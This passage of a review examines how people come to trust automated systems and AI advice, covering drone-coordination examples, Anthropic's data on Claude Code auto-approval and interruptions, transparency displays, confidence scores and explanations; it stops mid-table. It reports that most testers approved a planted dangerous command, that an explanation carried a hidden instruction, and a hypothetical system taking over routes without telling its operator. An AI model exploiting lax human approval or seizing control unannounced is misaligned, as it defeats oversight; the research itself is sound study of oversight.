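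*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) found that expectations also shaped trust. In its online experiment, people tried to detect deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings made by AI. Some received an AI's advice while they were deciding, and others after an initial judgment. The advice improved detection, and its timing made no difference to performance. A computational model of people's choices indicated that their willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which changed over the task according to how able they expected it to be. If the same holds for drones, two coordinators who see the same crash may react differently because one had heard that the drones almost never fail. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025), a deepfake experiment with 400 participants, found that people also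 adjusted their dependence on the AI to the risk they perceived. A model that only counts successes and failures would leave out both expectations and perceived risk.

### When the error comes

In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust. With the amounts used above, 13 successes and one failure leave the coordinator's trust at 0.75 whether the failure came first or last. A memory model predicts that order matters. In a simplified version, where the weight of each memory is inversely proportional to the square root of its age, the coordinator would expect success 96 percent of the time if the failure came first and 84 percent if it came last.

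Freel and colleagues asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI made either no errors or one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. A separate group had judged in advance how severe the error was.

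Trust averaged 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. Severity made a much larger difference. When the error came last, trust averaged 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was minor. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military setting, people who saw a severe error last trusted the AI 0.85 points less than the severe condition's control group, which saw no errors. In the social media setting, no difference between groups was statistically significant.

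This is moderate evidence that a late, severe error damages trust unusually badly. The researchers divided the participants among 16 groups, or about 23 people each. When they left out everyone who had seen no error, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They also asked about trust only once, soon after the last image, so people who saw the error last had no chance to see the AI do well again. Their trust might have recovered after another ten images.

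Earlier experiments with robots had conflicting results on when errors harm trust most. Freel and colleagues cite one in which failures at the end of a task did the most harm, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors at the beginning did. Both could be right, because an early error can spoil a first impression, while a late one is fresh in the memory and leaves no time to rebuild trust. Recovery may also depend on how much harm the error did. In a study by Correia and colleagues, an explanation did little to restore trust after a robot's error had serious consequences.

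A coordinator whose drone crashes at dusk may therefore start the next morning's search trusting the drones less than their record justifies. Conversely, Freel and colleagues warn that a company could arrange a system's outputs so that a session ends on a success, which might raise trust without making the system more accurate.

### Months of experience with a coding agent

Guo and Yang's participants spent about an hour on their task, and Freel and colleagues' spent about 14 minutes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyzes much longer use of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. With full auto-approval, it acted without asking, but the user could still interrupt it.

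People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose as well, from 5 percent of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The coordinator would make the same change if she stopped approving every route and watched the flights instead. On this interpretation, people trust the agent more with experience but keep paying attention. The figures could also reflect habit, or a difference between the people who keep using the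 product and those who give up.

If trust is becoming calibrated, people should give the agent more freedom where it performs well. Some of Anthropic's internal data fit this. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Anthropic used Claude itself to judge whether the tasks had succeeded, and interventions would also have fallen if employees had become less careful.

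Other data fit less well with the idea that people match their checking to the risk of failure. Among businesses and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. If agents fail more often on complex tasks, we would expect calibrated users to check those more. Anthropic gives two plausible explanations, that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Neither shows that people have adjusted their checking to the risk.

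The rise in interruptions is better evidence of attention, though the change in settings may explain part of it. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. If this were the whole explanation, and all sessions had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21 percent of turns with auto-approval and only 1 percent without it to produce the overall rates of 5 and 9 percent. A gap that large seems unlikely, so something else probably changed too. Experienced users may watch more closely, or they may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

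People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. In Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, people had already received enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence of habit. Users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to take a single action. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since nearly all the requests may have been safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers blocked it. If they approved ordinary requests as often as regular users do, they were only about 11 percentage points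 more likely to block the dangerous command than an ordinary request.

The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The decline could be due to habit or fatigue, or to differences between testers, if those who clicked through requests fastest were also the most likely to reach 50. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so habits formed during the session can't explain most of the misses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated check. Regular users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they may still have been judging the agent's work even if they had stopped reading routine requests.

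The third possibility is that individual users barely change. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 16 of the first group and 24 of the second are still using the product months later, auto-approval will have risen from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their behavior. Anthropic's curves, published on February 18, 2026, cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by then, a person would have had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may well have differed from the average newcomer from the start.

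Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations. If only the mix of users is changing, each person's use of auto-approval should stay about the same. If individuals auto-approve more, researchers would still need to know which of the agent's actions were wrong to tell calibrated trust from habit. People with calibrated trust should interrupt mainly when the agent is making a mistake, while people acting out of habit should let more mistakes pass. Future data on auto-approval will be harder to interpret because Anthropic announced that, from August 14, 2026, an automated check would replace most permission requests by default on several of its plans. Users who keep that default may trust the agent, or they may never have thought about the setting.

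## Showing the system's state, reasoning and forecasts

The coordinator can learn from the drones' record how often they are right, but she needs information about this particular flight to judge whether the route now on her screen is a bad one. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Hussein and colleagues compared trust based on reliability with trust based on transparency, using a simulated swarm of drones. People relied on the swarm more and rejected fewer of its recommendations overall when their trust came mainly from its reliability, but they rejected more of the bad recommendations and did better at the task when their trust came mainly from transparency.

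Transparency may therefore help people judge when to trust a system, which a good track record does not do. How much it helps depends on what the display shows and what the person can do with the information.

### The SAT model, level by level

The most common basis for such displays is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which eight of the 17 experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues used. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The model sets out what a system should show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what it expects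 to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain that forecast is.

For a single drone route, the coordinator's screen might show the following:

| Level | On the screen |
|---|---|
| 1. State, goal and action | Drone 3, battery 62%. Proposes to leave the ridge and search the east gully, arriving at 14:20. |
| 2. Reasoning | Wind in the gully will exceed this drone's limit at about 14:45. The ridge stays flyable until dusk. The last phone signal came from just below the gully. |
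| 3. Forecast and uncertainty | Should cover 70–85% of the gully and return with 20–30% battery. The wind forecast comes from a station 4 km away and could be 15 minutes out. |

Each level could expose a different mistake. Level 1 is enough to reveal the mistake if the ground crew has already searched the gully. At Level 2, the coordinator might notice that the software is still using a phone signal that the police have traced to somebody else. At Level 3, she might decide that 20 percent battery leaves too little margin for the headwind on the way back.

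A system can show its reasoning through graphics instead of text. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell in which a vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner and fainter if it is poorly equipped for the job. If the software passed over the nearest drone because it had no thermal camera, the coordinator would see a large, faint icon and understand the choice at a glance.

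In Endsley's account, each level of situation awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues do not think transparency has to work this way. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. This is sensible, but the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed cannot test it, because they all added information cumulatively. If people do better with all three levels than with two, it is unclear whether the forecast would have worked as well without the reasoning.

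Uncertainty is the hardest part to display. People misread probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 percent looks small even though it cuts the chance of failure to a fifth. Chen and colleagues conclude that designers should consider ranges instead of single numbers, prefer graphics to numerals, and train people to read them. They cite an air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues in which a graphic showing the spread of likely values worked better than a single probability, even one shown with the logic behind it. They also cite Rovira and colleagues, who colored each piece of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability. People's performance fell less under heavy demands when they had the colored display. A red mark on the wind reading would show the coordinator that it needs checking.

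Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to help people accept more of the good proposals and reject more of the bad ones. They explicitly did not expect it to raise trust. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, trust should fall. They also list an easily overlooked error, in which the operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. For example, the coordinator might rightly decide against sending the drone to the gully, then send it somewhere worse. An experiment that offers only a better and a worse plan cannot detect this error, because rejecting the worse plan means choosing the better one.

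### What the machine understands of the person

The 2014 SAT model covers only what the person should know about the machine. A year earlier, Lyons had proposed that the machine should also receive information about the person. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defense department, describes Lyons's scheme. In that scheme, "robot-to-human" transparency covers the machine's purpose, task, method of analysis and view of its surroundings, much of which overlaps with the SAT levels.

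The other part, "robot-of-human" transparency, covers the machine's information about the person. The machine should show its record of who is responsible for each task, how independently it is currently operating, and its assessment of the person's condition, such as whether she seems tired or overloaded. The coordinator's screen might show that she approves the search routes while the drones choose their own landing spots. It might also show that six proposals are waiting, that she is answering more slowly than an hour ago, and that the software can hold the less urgent proposals. If she is slow only because she is on the radio to the ground crew, she could then correct the assessment. She would have no chance to do so if the software judged her overloaded and started approving routes itself without telling her.

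Researchers have tested this half of the scheme much less. Only one of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used Lyons's model. The display in that experiment showed what a self-driving car was doing, why, and what it perceived. In another experiment, an automated wingman notified a pilot when it was supporting the pilot or correcting a mistake, and perceived workload fell. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) later added two-way transparency to the SAT model. It describes a supply-carrying robot whose display includes the robot's estimate of what the soldiers around it are doing. Controls for correcting the robot were planned as a later step.

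### Judging proposals

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test of the SAT levels. Participants played the operator of several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

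At the lowest level, participants saw only the basic plan. The next level added the agent's reasoning, shown in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level added uncertainty, shown by transparent wedges and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

In Bhaskara's study, participants accepted the agent's correct recommendations about 76 percent of the time with the basic plan, 87 percent with reasoning added, and 89 percent with both reasoning and uncertainty information. The last two rates did not differ statistically. Since the agent was right five times at each level, adding reasoning led to about one more correct recommendation being accepted for every two people, and adding uncertainty information led to about one more for every ten. Neither workload nor response time rose with transparency.

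Accepting good plans more often does not by itself show that people are better at telling good plans from bad ones. However, van de Merwe and colleagues found three experiments in which people both accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones, and only one that measured these decisions and found no effect.

The study's design suggests why showing the agent's reasoning could help. Participants had been told things that the agent had not taken into account, so once they saw the reasons for its recommendation, they could compare them with what they knew. The coordinator would be in the same position if she had just heard that a rockfall had closed the gully. If the software had better information than she did, its reasons would be much less useful to her because she would have nothing to check them against.

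Participants also reported more trust when the display showed more information. The agent was wrong equally often at every level, so the higher ratings cannot reflect a better agent. People may have trusted it too little at first, or they may have liked the fuller display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* also raises the possibility that they came to trust the agent because it showed its uncertainty. Bhaskara's review found no consistent pattern across experiments. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, trust rose only when uncertainty information was added. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, trust rose when the display included the agent's reasoning, and adding uncertainty information did not raise it further.

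Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran a longer version of this kind of task with 131 students. Each student completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. Participants always saw how much weight each factor carried. In half the missions, they also saw how the program had made its calculations, which conditions it had considered (such as rain on the route), and how these would affect each vehicle.

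With the fuller display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported lower workload. They had to work out for themselves whatever the simpler display left out. Chen and colleagues had predicted that extra information would increase workload, but that a system could offset some of the increase by doing complex calculations for the operator.

Tatasciore and colleagues also report that in two of their group's previous experiments, people with a transparent display were better at telling good advice from bad but more inclined to agree with the advice overall. Most of the improvement came from accepting good advice rather than from rejecting bad advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, more transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice and at telling good from bad. These results conflict with Hussein's, in which transparency mainly increased correct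 rejections. Perhaps people who read the system's reasons closely use them to check the advice, while those who read them less closely take them as a sign that somebody has already checked it.

### Confidence labels and reminders

If people agree because they don't read the reasons closely, a system could tell them when to pay more attention. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by giving 67 of their 131 participants a label on every recommendation, saying that the program was either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. (People also receive confidence scores with AI advice outside operator displays, which is a subject of its own.)

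The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, trust, workload or speed, whether the display was simple or full. But participants did use them, taking longer and rejecting more advice, both good and bad, when the program was only somewhat confident.

These changes can cancel out. Suppose the drones' software labels 40 routes "somewhat confident", and 25 of them are good. Without the label, the coordinator accepts 20 of the good routes and rejects 6 of the 15 bad ones, so she is right 26 times. The label makes her warier, so she accepts only 16 of the good routes but rejects 10 of the bad ones, and she is again right 26 times. She would gain from the label only if she used the extra time to find out which routes are bad.

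In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a graph of an automated system's confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft. The graph reduced over-reliance on the advice, but many pilots made it a rule to disagree whenever the system's confidence was low, and so rejected some correct advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues expected the label to prompt people to study the reasons at the right moments. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more direct prompt, again in a task with unmanned vehicles. Whenever their trust was inappropriate, some participants received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make them more accurate or increase the benefit of transparency. The fuller display again improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust. A general instruction to be careful may be too vague to help because it does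 not identify which part of the proposal might be wrong, while the fuller display gives people particular facts to check.

### Supervising and monitoring

Most of these results come from people who had to accept or reject each proposal. Results were more mixed across all 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, some showed an improvement and others showed no effect. Differences in how it was measured may explain part of this. In one experiment, people did better on a test of what they knew about the situation but did not rate their own awareness higher. Self-ratings may mostly reflect how confident people feel.

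Workload rose in only two of the experiments, which is encouraging for designers. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the fuller display. In the other, people rated their physical effort higher, apparently because there was more text to read. However, 12 of the 17 experiments used non-experts, typically students or local residents, and some had as few as ten participants. Students who do one simulated task for an hour may have spare attention that a working operator lacks.

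In six of the 17 experiments people judged proposals, in five they supervised a system, and in six they only monitored one. Transparency improved performance fairly consistently when people judged proposals and moderately when they supervised. It had no clear benefit when they only monitored.

Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, which van de Merwe and colleagues describe, help to explain the difference. In the first two, licensed nuclear plant operators ran the plant themselves, with automation controlling individual components. The transparent version showed what the automation was doing next to the relevant component, and added more detailed displays and messages. Operators with this version responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and reported lower workload. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when spoken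 messages explained what equipment had failed and why.

In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold while the operators watched and intervened if it stopped. Some operators had separate displays showing the agent's current step, its alerts, and its past and present activities. The others had to infer all this from the plant's readings. The separate displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or the operators' success in reaching their goals. Operators with these displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and carried out fewer checks.

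An operator about to act on a valve can immediately use a note beside it showing that the controller is closing it, because the note saves her from working that out. An operator watching an agent run the whole plant seldom has a decision to make, and a screen about the agent is one more thing to watch besides the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow both at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

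This explanation is plausible, though Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments cannot confirm it. Between the second and third experiments, the automation took on a much larger job, the operators had less to do, and the information moved to separate screens. If the separate screens caused the problem, a designer could fix it by moving the information, such as by marking the coordinator's wind warning on the drone's path on the map instead of listing it on a second monitor. If the problem arose because the operators had too little to decide, moving the warning would not help much.

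The weak results for pure monitoring also partly reflect what researchers measured. Only one of the six monitoring experiments measured performance, and it found no difference. People's understanding can still improve. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports an experiment in which people looked out for threats while keeping track of the supply-carrying robot. When the display included the robot's forecasts as well as its reasoning, people understood its actions better and predicted its next state more accurately, with no increase in workload. Also showing uncertainty gave no further benefit. The gains were modest, and people did not have to make any decisions about the robot, where better understanding might have improved performance.

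### Army aviators and adaptive automation

A recent US Army experiment found that a transparent display could do harm. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 Army aviators perform four tasks at once on a simulator. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over part of the work. It showed its state and reasons in only some sessions. The researchers also varied the handoff, either letting the aviator choose whether to hand over work or having the software take over automatically.

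The transparent display increased workload, and the aviators handled their tasks less efficiently. They were also worse at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen next. Transparency alone did not measurably raise trust, which depended more on the method of handoff. When aviators could choose whether to hand over control, they trusted the automation more, relied on it more appropriately, and understood the situation better during the handoff. They did best with the plainer display and a voluntary handoff, and worst when a transparent system took over without giving them a choice.

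The forced handoff resembles Lyons's suggestion that a machine could take control if the person's condition made it unsafe to wait. The results suggest that software should normally offer help and let the person decide, even when there is good evidence that she is overloaded, but they do not rule out a forced handoff in an emergency.

Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with the reasons available on request or during particular phases of a flight. This advice seems too general for one experiment with 24 people and one version of a transparent display, which may have been badly laid out for the purpose. The aviators were also already handling four tasks when they were shown information about the software, whereas Tatasciore and colleagues' students had only one decision to make and were shown information about that decision. Expertise is unlikely to fully explain the difference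 in results, because Skraaning and Jamieson's licensed operators benefited from transparency in two experiments out of three. Too much detail can also cause problems, even for someone with a single decision to make.

### Two meta-analyses

Researchers have reached different conclusions about the average effect of transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues cite reviews, including a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without slower decisions or higher workload. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

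The two findings are compatible. Failing to establish an effect does not show that there is none, and ten studies with varied tasks may be too few to tell whether one exists. Task performance also depends on more than accurate use of automation.

The average effect of transparency may also not be worth estimating. If transparency helps people who judge proposals but does little for people who watch an agent run a plant, the result of a meta-analysis will depend on how many studies of each kind it includes. The coordinator's designer would learn more from the experiments closest to her job, in which people accept or reject plans for unmanned vehicles. Most of these support showing the system's reasons.

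Even so, the advice in Mercado and colleagues' and Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments was wrong between a quarter and three-eighths of the time, so participants had good reason to check it. A working drone system should be far more reliable. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, in which participants knew beforehand how reliable the advice would be. Transparency helped them reject bad advice when they expected the advice to be less reliable, but not when they expected it to be highly reliable, possibly because they no longer examined the reasons closely enough. If the drones are right 19 times in 20, the coordinator may not read the explanation for the one bad route, even if it is excellent.

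## Confidence scores and explanations of AI advice

If only one proposal in 20 is bad, the coordinator needs a signal that helps her find it. The software could show a confidence score for each route or explain why it chose the route. Researchers have mostly tested these two signals on people at a computer who have only the advice to think about, such as advice on whether a review is positive or whether a student will drop out. A signal helps if it makes people better at telling good advice from bad.

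### What a confidence score can do

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the system's record. If the software labels a set of routes 80 percent likely to be good, 80 percent of them should turn out to be good. Telling people a system's overall accuracy can also affect how much they rely on it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of a combat identification aid in which people who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more than people who did not.

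Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores for individual cases. Their 72 participants read profiles from the 1994 US census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, they could keep it or use an AI model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were calibrated, which is not true of every AI model's scores.

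Without a confidence score, participants switched to the model's prediction about equally often whether the model's confidence was high or low. With the score, they switched more often when its confidence was above 80 percent. The score had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its prediction. The score therefore helped calibrate trust but did not make people's final decisions more accurate.

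The software's confidence score helps the coordinator decide whether to keep her own judgment when the two disagree. Suppose each judges whether a gully is safe to fly in, so exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. She is right 65 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases where the software is 60 percent confident, only the software will be right in 210 and only she will be right in 260, so she should keep her own judgment when they disagree. In 1,000 cases where it is 90 percent confident, those numbers will be 315 and 65, so she should switch to the software's.

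Suppose instead that the gullies that are hard for the software are hard for her too, and she is right in only 55 percent of them. The software alone is then right 270 times and she alone 220 times, and the software is right more often than she is even when it is only 60 percent confident. She does best to follow it at both levels of confidence, so the score makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues' participants were in this position. They were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent, and the model did better at every level of confidence.

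The example also shows that a calibrated confidence score can mislead someone who disagrees with the advice. In the first version, the software is right in 60 percent of its low-confidence cases but in only 45 percent of those where the coordinator disagrees, because her disagreement is evidence that the software is wrong.

More recent evidence suggests that confidence scores are least useful when people and AI disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with 16 AI agents built by different people. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer. When the players and the agents disagreed, choosing by confidence was little better than chance. For example, when teams had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine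 in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent. Scores from different systems may not be comparable, so a coordinator whose drones run different software shouldn't choose a route by score alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tested replacing the score with a bar chart that showed how far each attribute, such as occupation or years of education, pushed the model toward its prediction. In theory, such a chart can show that a prediction is uncertain, because no bar stands out when the model has little evidence to use. But people with the chart switched about equally often at every level of confidence, as they did with no information. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

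### Explanations and acceptance

Several experiments before 2020 seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people judged 51 percent of hotel reviews correctly on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone judged 87 percent correctly. With such a gap, people's accuracy could rise simply because they agreed with the AI more often, as in the earlier example of 100 proposals.

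Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the test questions. Some participants saw its advice with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

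The explanations did not measurably improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time with the score alone and 88 percent when the AI also explained its answer. Explanations tended to help people when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law school questions they hurt people when the AI was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

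The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy on them by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task without help, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. They may have seen enough obvious mistakes to become wary of the AI. If so, a convincing explanation does less harm to people who already know how the system fails.

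Bansal and colleagues also tried to make explanations less one-sided. When the AI's confidence was low, it highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer as well. People agreed less often with its low-confidence advice but were no more accurate, since doubting a recommendation only helps someone who can then find the right answer. Replacing the AI's highlights with ones chosen by a person did not measurably help either, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem.

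Every group that received AI advice also saw confidence scores, so these results show that explanations add little beyond the scores, but not how much the scores themselves contributed.

### Why explanations fail to improve discrimination

One possible reason is that people don't read explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8 percent of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong option, and 87 percent of those who saw it did not comply.

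The second figure probably exaggerates the problem. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case in the set, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. They had little reason to study an explanation of something they already believed.

Failure to read the explanations also can't account for the rise in acceptance, since an explanation nobody looks at should have no effect. In Spillner and colleagues' data, a bar chart multiplied the odds that people would switch to the AI's answer by about 4.9 compared with no explanation, and a written explanation of the same information multiplied them by about 6.5. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the researchers looked for these patterns only after finding that their original assumptions about attention were wrong.

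A second account is that people may glance at a fluent explanation and take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. If so, explanations should raise acceptance of both good and bad advice. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants without AI experience who saw written explanations switched to correct advice 77 percent of the time and to wrong advice 73 percent of the time. For those with AI experience, the figures were 51 and 37 percent. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) also cites research in which people thought they understood a system better after reading explanations that contained no useful information.

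A third account, from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, is that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. Suppose that one in five of the drones' routes is bad and a bad route wastes 20 minutes. Assume also that a check catches every bad route and that the coordinator can replace one without losing time. If she accepts every route unchecked, she loses an average of four minutes per route, so a one-minute check is worth making but a six-minute one is not. If only one route in 40 is bad, she loses an average of half a minute per route by not checking, and even the one-minute check is not worth making. An operator of a very reliable system may therefore have a sensible reason to stop reading explanations.

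Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, where people could find the exit themselves fairly easily. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy also rose there, so people had not simply become more suspicious of all advice.

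Further studies in the series supported the account. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. Spillner and colleagues' later data also fit the account. People have little to gain by checking AI advice that agrees with them, and participants spent less time checking it.

The effort involved explains why people don't check an explanation, but not why an unchecked one makes them more likely to accept the advice. Explaining that also requires the second account. The most plausible combination of the two is that people check an explanation when doing so takes little effort and is worthwhile, and otherwise treat it as a sign that the advice is good.

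### Making people think first

If people rely on quick impressions, an interface could force them to think. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs. One required people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. According to Miller and to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they also followed correct advice less often. Overall performance did not measurably improve. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs under which they performed best.

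Cognitive forcing therefore seems to make people more cautious without making them much better at judging advice. Later data from Spillner and colleagues are consistent with this. All the participants they analyzed had to make a first choice, but still switched to wrong advice 34 percent of the time and refused correct advice 52 percent of the time. The longer participants had spent on the first choice, the less likely they were to change it. They may have been surer of their answer or become attached to it. If they became attached, forcing people to commit to an answer would replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

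Miller also objects that experts' quick judgments are often good. In one study of gastroenterology diagnoses, intuition did better than step-by-step reasoning. If software makes someone who has coordinated searches for 20 years justify every choice, it may worsen her decisions as well as slow her down.

### Explanations that people can check

If people accept AI advice because checking it takes too much effort, making explanations easier to verify may help. Vasconcelos and colleagues' highlighted path is an extreme case, because anyone who follows it from the start of the maze to the exit without meeting a wall knows the answer is right. The researchers also wrote the path out as a list of turns ("left, up, right"), which contains the same information but is much harder to check against the maze.

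Most explanations of AI advice don't help people check whether the advice is right. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study could see that a student's grades counted heavily in the AI's prediction, and they could agree that grades matter, but they couldn't tell from this whether the student would drop out. The explanation "terrain and weather favor the gully" has the same problem for the coordinator. "The wind in the gully will reach 45 km/h at 14:45, and this drone's limit is 40" is better because she can look up both numbers.

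Facts that are easy to check may not settle the question, since the gully could be the wrong place to look even if both numbers are correct.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller goes further and proposes that the system stop making recommendations. Instead, the person names an option, and the system gives evidence for and against it. The coordinator might suggest the gully, and the software would show that the last phone signal came from nearby but that the wind will soon be too strong. She could then ask about the ridge. Miller calls this "evaluative AI" and argues that it matches how experts think, since they tend to come up with a few likely options and then look for evidence for and against each.

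Evaluative AI gives no recommendation, so people can't accept one blindly. But they can still over-rely on the evidence it presents, which may be wrong or incomplete. They also lose information if the system is more accurate than they are. In the gully example above, a coordinator who was right less often than the software would have done best to follow its recommendation, which evaluative AI would not give her.

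Miller's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, though Miller reports asking an audience whether they would prefer a friend who gives an answer and defends it or one who criticizes their own ideas. Only three of more than 100 people chose the first. This is weak support, since Buçinca and colleagues found that people can perform worse with what they prefer. Bansal and colleagues' two-sided highlights did not improve accuracy, but they only partially test Miller's idea because participants still saw a recommendation.

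Miller limits the proposal to decisions that are fairly important, don't come up often, and leave time to explore the options. The coordinator could use it in the evening to plan the next day's search, but hardly while new proposals arrive every minute.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give supporting details with their answers, whether or not users want them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of these details in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which gave wrong answers half the time. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

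| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
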